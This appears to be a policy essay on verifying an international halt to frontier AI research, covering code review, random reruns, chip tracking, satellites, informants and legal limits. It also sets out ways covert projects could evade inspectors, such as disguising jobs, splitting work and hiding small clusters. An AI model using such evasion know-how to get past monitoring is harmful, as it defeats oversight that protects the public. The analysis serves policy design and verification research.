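Scher thinks a check on finished methods would be especially useful. Laboratories would submit the code they use for training on declared clusters, and inspectors or their software would look for anything unfamiliar. The draft agreement proposes a list of approved methods for the medium-sized runs it allows, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A new method in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, wherever it took place.

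The check works because a violator would eventually want a lot of computing power. Suppose a group finds a better method on 16 H100s, the most the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. At 30% of peak speed, those chips would need about six and a half years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, while a declared site with 10,000 H100s could complete it in four days. The group would therefore have a strong reason to take its method to the declared site. The inspectors there would not need to have found the group's laboratory or seen its experiments.

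An approved list also makes the rules easier to define. The laboratory may use only the methods on the list, so inspectors don't have to predict whether a new one is dangerous. But developers adjust dozens of settings in every run, and the list would have to specify which adjustments count as a new method. Developers could accumulate gains using only listed methods if it allowed too many adjustments, while allowing too few would stop routine work until inspectors had considered each change.

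There is evidence that many large gains grow with the size of the run. This makes the check more valuable, because a method found in small experiments would deliver most of its benefit in a run that inspectors could see. As Scher acknowledges, the check does not help against a project that finds and uses its methods entirely at an undeclared site.

### A month with 1,000 small jobs

Suppose a laboratory has a license to serve existing models but not to develop new ones. It has 10,000 H100s, and besides answering customers it runs 1,000 small jobs in a month. Of these, 900 are ordinary tests of its service. Another 60 train small models to compare a new method with an old one. The last 40 involve no training and test a new way for an existing model to solve harder problems by making many attempts. The jobs in these last two groups are forbidden, and each takes 10^21 FLOP.

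Counting computation would reveal almost nothing about the forbidden jobs. Each is a tenth of the size at which the draft agreement would begin to monitor training. Together they take about 93,000 chip-hours at 30% utilization, or 1.3% of what the site can supply in a month, which is well within the accounting's margin of error.

At the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, their detector would flag about 59 of the 60 training jobs and about 29 of the other 940. Inspectors would have 88 jobs to ask about, two-thirds of them violations. If the training jobs were as well disguised as the hardest examples in the study, the detector might still catch 26 of the 60, and one would be enough to begin an inquiry. But the training jobs resemble each other, so a disguise that worked for one might work for nearly all of them.

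Code review could catch both kinds of forbidden job if the laboratory submitted the code it actually ran. To check that it had, inspectors could pick jobs at random, rerun them and compare the results with the records, as Baker and colleagues proposed for large runs. If the laboratory had falsified the records of all 100 forbidden jobs, a random sample of 44 jobs would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Even if all 44 were as large as the forbidden jobs, rerunning them would cost only about $80,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

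| Check | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each run | Nothing, since every job is below the threshold | All 100 forbidden jobs |
| Registration of plans | Any forbidden job that its researchers described honestly | Jobs with false descriptions |
| Detection of training from chip readings | About 59 of the 60 training jobs, if undisguised | The 40 jobs without training |
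| Monitoring of inference content | Forbidden work that AI systems planned or carried out on the site's chips | Work that people planned without AI, and well-disguised text |
| AI-assisted code review | Both kinds of forbidden job | Code that the laboratory withheld or replaced |
| Random reruns | False records, with a 99% chance if 44 jobs are rerun | Most programs with only a few forbidden jobs |
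| Resident auditors | Staff and meetings that don't fit the license | Most individual jobs |
| Review of training methods | All 60 training jobs, if the review covers every size of run | All 60 if it starts at 10^22 FLOP, until somebody uses the method in a larger run |

When inspectors sample a laboratory's jobs, dividing research into many small experiments gives them more chances to find something, whereas it hides the research from run-level inspection. If the laboratory ran ten forbidden jobs instead of 100, the same sample of 44 would have about a 36% chance of including at least one. A patient laboratory could therefore still do a little forbidden research, though ten experiments a month is a slow pace when even a good researcher's best ideas usually fail.

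The example also makes the inspectors' job easier because the license is narrow. If the laboratory could legally do controlled research, many of its ordinary jobs would also train small models. The detector would flag hundreds of permitted jobs, and inspectors would have to rely on code review to judge which methods were forbidden.

### Secrets and privacy

Automated review is usually proposed for companies that don't want to show anyone their code. It would satisfy both a company and a rival government only if both trusted the reviewing system. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and would allow more automated checks and less physical access at the most sensitive sites. A leak would also harm the agreement, because an inspector who took a better algorithm home would spread what the agreement was meant to contain.

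The tools differ greatly in how much they intrude on privacy. A power sensor reveals nothing about what anyone wrote, while a classifier run on all inference processes ordinary users' medical questions, legal problems and private letters. Companies already do this to some extent, but users might reasonably object more when the monitoring serves a treaty and a foreign official oversees it. Scher would have people read the material only after an automated system had flagged it.

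He also lists monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure rooms without personal devices. Banks and defense contractors use similar measures, though usually without outside inspectors overseeing them. He thinks close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people, so inspection could become less intrusive for researchers as AI systems take over more of the work. This would not help users whose conversations pass through the same chips.

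### American constitutional law

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how American courts might treat two policies: classifying AI research as secret, and requiring approval before a developer trains or releases a model. Classification would be much harder to defend than required approval, because they expect a court to treat it as a classic prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional, so the government would have to prove that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, which would be difficult for one paper about one training method.

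The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether this rule violates the First Amendment right to free speech.

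Mark and Scher think approval rules would probably survive a court challenge, even if the First Amendment protects some AI development. They expect the amendment to protect algorithms but probably not model weights, the parameters that training produces. Congress would need to pass a new law, since agencies can't claim such broad powers on their own. Ordinary rulemaking might also be too slow to keep up with AI.

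This suggests that the United States could inspect research more easily by licensing it than by keeping it secret. A license can require a company to keep records, register its jobs and admit auditors without stopping anyone from publishing. Reviewing papers before publication does restrict publication, as does the draft agreement's ban on teaching and publishing banned research. A ban on running an experiment falls between these two kinds of rules, and its legal status is uncertain.

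Their analysis covers free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection, but not the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, which inspectors would also have to respect. Government inspectors already work inside nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, so the law can accommodate permanent inspection of a dangerous industry. Searching an independent researcher's home or personal computer would raise much harder questions.

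### Blocked safety research and political abuse

A research ban could also stop the work needed to lift it safely. Scher and colleagues would end their halt only after researchers had learned to make powerful AI reliably do what people intend and had done so for years. Much of that work involves training small models. For example, Anthropic trained models by a new method in an experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The method might produce a more capable model if it worked at full scale.

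The draft's controlled class would let such research continue under monitoring. Its success would depend on how quickly reviewers made decisions and how they treated doubtful cases. Reviewers would have a reason to refuse too often, because they might be blamed for a catastrophe if they approved a dangerous project but would rarely hear about it if they blocked a useful one. Scher acknowledges that even well-meaning governments could damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly.

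He also warns that governments could use these tools for political repression. An agency that tracks where researchers work, reads their files and decides what they may investigate could do the same to its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivaled power with little public oversight. They propose shared international control, narrow powers and public reporting as safeguards.

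This is a serious reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But it only compares inspection with having no agreement, so a reader could accept it and still prefer the less intrusive tools. Power sensors, a register of computing jobs and review of training code would give a government much less to abuse than tracking researchers' movements or reading every conversation with an AI system, but they would also miss more research.

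### What companies have accepted so far

Current practice in the United States is far from any of this. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December the companies agreed on dates.

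By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

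These auditors would differ from Scher's. The companies will choose and hire them, and can end the arrangement. The dated commitments concern models and safety controls, so an auditor could fulfill them without looking at any small experiments. Even so, auditors will learn how a frontier laboratory keeps its records and what it takes to check them, and anyone who later inspects research would need to know both.

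The bills before Congress also deal mainly with models. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's own proposal, which leaked in October, arguably makes it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the nuclear model. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

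Evaluators based at a laboratory only to test finished models would learn little about its experiments. To inspect research, they would also need the job logs, the code and the authority to rerun a sample of the experiments. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and enforcing such a limit would require internal evidence of the kind that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment.

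## Whether research at undeclared sites could be found

Inspectors must find a laboratory before they can read its code and rerun its jobs. Scher therefore regards secret data centers as the hardest problem in verifying a ban on research. People could run forbidden experiments there, and AI systems could work through ideas and write code with nobody monitoring the output. For now, most projects need both skilled people and chips, so investigators can look for either, but once AI systems can do most of the research, a project will need only the chips.

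Research at an undeclared site may not need many chips. Of the algorithmic innovations whose hardware Barnett could determine, about half used fewer than 8 H100 equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

### Who might hide research

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established company, and academics or other small groups. The state project is the most capable. He compares it to a secret Manhattan Project, with its own data centers and good security, that inspectors may not suspect exists. It would need undeclared chips, a building with enough power and cooling, a capable model to start from, and staff who could keep a secret. A government can supply all of this and keep its own police and regulators away. Other states would have to rely on what they could see from outside, such as gaps in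 chip sales records, a building with unusually high cooling capacity for its size, or scientists who leave good jobs for no obvious reason.

An established company is easier to watch. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, a startup that trains models on computers in many places. Inspectors already know these companies, which generally obey the law. Such a company already has the experts and the models, so it would mainly need a hidden place to work, probably on rented chips. Renting them would leave records of contracts and payments, and many employees could notice that colleagues and money had gone elsewhere.

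Academics and small groups have the least money, and Scher expects ideology to motivate some of them. They would need a few servers costing several hundred thousand dollars, or rented time on someone else's. He thinks that if they progressed at all, they would do so slowly with contributions from many people, or by finding a new approach to AI. Investigators could find the publications, events or messages to strangers that a group would need to attract many collaborators, but a few friends working in secret would leave almost no trace.

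### What satellites and sales records would find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare three tasks in enforcing a limit on computing: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor or track each known chip wherever it is, but a small data center is hard to tell from an ordinary building.

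A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Its chips fit in about 2,000 square meters. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. The table also shows how much computation each size of site could do in a year at 30% of peak speed.

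| H100 equivalents | Power | What a satellite might notice | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large cooling plant | 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers out of proportion to the building | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-meter container | 10^24 |

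The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is thin, because it comes from one program, by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The amount of computing that can be done below the limit will also grow. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the performance of chips per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that draws 10 megawatts today would draw about 1 megawatt in five years, and its cooling would no longer stand out.

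Electricity records are of limited help in finding undeclared sites because many facilities draw similar amounts of power. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and so do many smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. The host government would also control access to the records, and a state with experience of naval reactors might generate the power itself.

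These figures describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The larger size is about as much computing power as a leading company used for a final training run in 2024.

For this reason, MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends putting more effort into counting chips than into searching for buildings. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, while nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap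 and Barten expect investigators to trace most of these, leaving roughly a million untraced.

They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It makes more sense as a limit on the total number of hidden chips, because a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and satellites would easily find them.

Smuggling shows how many chips can end up with unrecorded buyers. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly as many as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. These chips are probably spread among many buyers, and China's government may be able to find most of them. But an American inspector could not check a Chinese declaration against Nvidia's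 sales records if those records list the wrong customers.

Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, assumes better results. In it, the United States and China jointly move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both countries audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Smugglers seem to have already diverted twice the share that would go untraced, so the estimate depends on real cooperation from both governments and from the chipmakers. The untraced 1.5% would still be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, more than OpenAI could have bought in 2024 with what it spent on research computing outside final training runs.

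The chip count would also have to begin before a treaty did. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk given while MIRI was drafting its agreement, worries that the United States and China would each set some chips aside for a secret project once they knew inspectors were coming. After chip factories were monitored, a hidden stock could grow only through theft, and its owners could not easily replace failed chips.

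MIRI found in 2026 that developers could exceed every current compute threshold by using distributed hardware too small to trigger monitoring, so chip counts matter more.

### Informants, interviews and inspections

People can reveal a site that satellites can't distinguish from others. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and both could start without new technology. His model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, lets them report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

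A treaty organization could not copy this scheme exactly, because nobody can collect a fine from a secret state project and give the informant a share. It would need its own fund to pay informants. Safety probably matters more than money to somebody inside such a project, and Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to the informant's whole family.

He also proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI research a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered the agency's employees to report any activity outside its charter. A leader who had approved a secret project could make this declaration insincerely, but it would still give the project's staff reason to doubt that their work was lawful.

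Intelligence agencies could search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring, intercept communications and recruit spies. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. Scher accepts that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because data centers and chips are the only inputs with much physical presence. Agencies can also wrongly conclude that a program exists. Scher's source for the methods that uncover hidden weapons programs is a 2004 British review, which the government ordered after investigators failed to find the weapons it had expected in Iraq.

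Published papers are an inexpensive source of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyzes scientific literature, and inspectors could do the same for AI. This would mainly catch people who continue their research openly, for example because they reject the ban on principle. A halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Such a halt would be a weaker clue in AI, where many companies already keep their best methods secret.

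Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, though for a researcher on a state project, that government would also be the employer.

How much interviews can achieve depends on how many people there are to interview. In his 2025 talk, Scher counted 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, perhaps 100,000 people including chip companies and other developers, and tens of millions of software engineers. At two interviews a day, one interviewer could see about 440 people a year. Five interviewers could see all the technical staff at the top AI companies each year, but seeing 100,000 people would take about 230 interviewers, and seeing 20 million software engineers would take about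 45,000.

A larger population also makes each suspicion less informative. Suppose 29 people work on a secret project and lie about it in interviews, which raise suspicion about 80% of those who lie and 10% of those who are honest. Interviewing 2,000 experts would raise suspicion about 23 members of the project and about 200 innocent people, so roughly one suspect in ten would be guilty. Interviewing 100,000 would raise suspicion about the same 23 members and about 10,000 innocent people.

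These error rates are only illustrative, and real ones could be worse. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would fund research into better lie detection and use weak signals only to decide whom to investigate further.

An inspection could settle a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No state has ever demanded one, probably because accusing another state is a serious diplomatic step, and an embarrassing one if inspectors find nothing. Making the accusation would be harder with AI, since a state might have little more than a cooling plant or a rumor to go on, and a small cluster leaves fewer traces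 than a chemical plant. The right to demand an inspection would still be useful if refusing one counted as evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a state won't cooperate.

Scher proposes search warrants for homes, files and computers, approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Research is difficult to do without writing things down, so searchers who arrived in time might find notes and records of experiments. He would also allow sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers or rent chips for a secret project.

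### How long a project could stay hidden

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely someone is to report it. If each of 29 members had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that somebody reported it within ten years would be about 95%, roughly the same as for a project of nearly 300 people lasting one year. If careful selection cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the ten-year figure would be only 25%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Baker and colleagues identify the loyalty of the people chosen as the weakness of whistleblower programs.

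Plan A contains the clearest published estimate of how long a hidden project could go undetected before it gained a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the untraced 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain that advantage. A simple comparison gives a similar order of magnitude. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, so the hidden project would have between a tenth and a seventh as much. If AI systems did all the research, work that took OpenAI a year would take the project seven to ten years. The project could be faster if it used all its chips for research, because OpenAI also uses chips to serve customers.

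In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and move fast enough, and concludes that a state would not find one worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. The objection has some force, because a low chance of success deters a state only if being caught would bring serious consequences.

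The decade is also not fixed, because chips and methods improve. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the arrangement would fail once somebody could train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware. Plan A proposes using the time before then to learn how to make powerful AI safe.

### What a ban would deter

Most people who could do forbidden research would probably stop if it became a crime. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its level before an agreement. He expects this because researchers and companies usually obey the law, partly for fear of punishment, and because the work would become shameful and investors would leave. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban. MIRI's draft agreement doesn't specify penalties, though Scher thinks they could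 include prison.

If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to research effort, cutting effort to 10% would reduce a threefold yearly gain to one of about 12%. A tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would then take 21 years instead of two, and two centuries at 1% of the effort. Progress would probably slow less than that, because laboratories now duplicate much of each other's work and the remaining researchers could choose the most promising ideas.

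The average also combines very different kinds of violators. The threat of prison should deter company managers and most academics, but it would do little to deter a state project, whose members would be obeying the government that controls the prisons. A single state project with 1.5% of the world's chips might account for most of the remaining effort. The ban would leave far fewer projects to look for, but the best-protected one might be among them.

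### When AI systems replace the experts

Every method of finding a project through its people becomes less effective as AI systems take over the work and the staff shrinks. AI systems are also easy to copy, and some useful ones run on consumer hardware. Scher said in his 2025 talk that inspectors would then have to find out whether anyone, anywhere, was running certain models, instead of where a few thousand people worked.

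Scher's 2026 paper considers ways to prevent such models from being built or spreading. An agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and forbid models that score above a set level on tests of AI research. Companies would guard the models they already had, and governments would discourage anyone from releasing downloadable models. Scher admits that testers can't yet determine the most a model can do, and that company security would probably not stop a determined state.

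These measures would have been more useful before capable open models were free to download. An agreement signed now could stop better research models from spreading, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

### Research without a large cluster

Suppose a hidden group has 100 H100s, which would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, and never gets more. In a year it could perform about 10^24 FLOP, enough for roughly 1,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. If 2% of its ideas worked, as Shazeer suggested for good researchers, it would find about 20 improvements. Their combined gain would be smaller than their separate gains imply, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined four improvements, and some would fail in larger models that the group did not have enough chips to train.

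The group could not pretrain a frontier model. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would occupy all its chips for about three years. The group could do more with a model someone else had trained. It could repeat the first round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 in less than eight months. It could keep about nine agents working around the clock if they and their experiments used computing at the same rate as Anthropic's. The result might be a better version of an open model, probably strongest at a narrow range of tasks.

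Reaching superintelligence would take far more. If it needed 10^29 FLOP with present methods, an assumption that nobody can check, the group would need methods 100,000 times as efficient to do it with one year's computing. That would take more than ten years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about 25 years at the 1.57-fold annual rate that Dwarkesh Podcast measured in small training runs. Both rates come from an open industry with thousands of researchers, so a few people working in secret would probably take longer.

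The group's methods could be more dangerous than its models. A good algorithm can be a few lines of code, and Scher observes that such small pieces of knowledge are hard to secure. Reviewing declared training for unfamiliar methods would keep the algorithm off monitored clusters, but a covert state project with 100,000 chips could use it without review. Academics who would never build a superintelligence themselves could thus help another violator build one sooner, perhaps without knowing that the other project existed.

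These calculations also assume that the group keeps to deep learning. Scher thinks a new approach is one of the few ways a small group could make rapid progress, and nobody can estimate how much computing an undiscovered approach would need. If it needed very little, chip records and satellites would not reveal the work, and other governments would probably learn of it only from someone the group had told.
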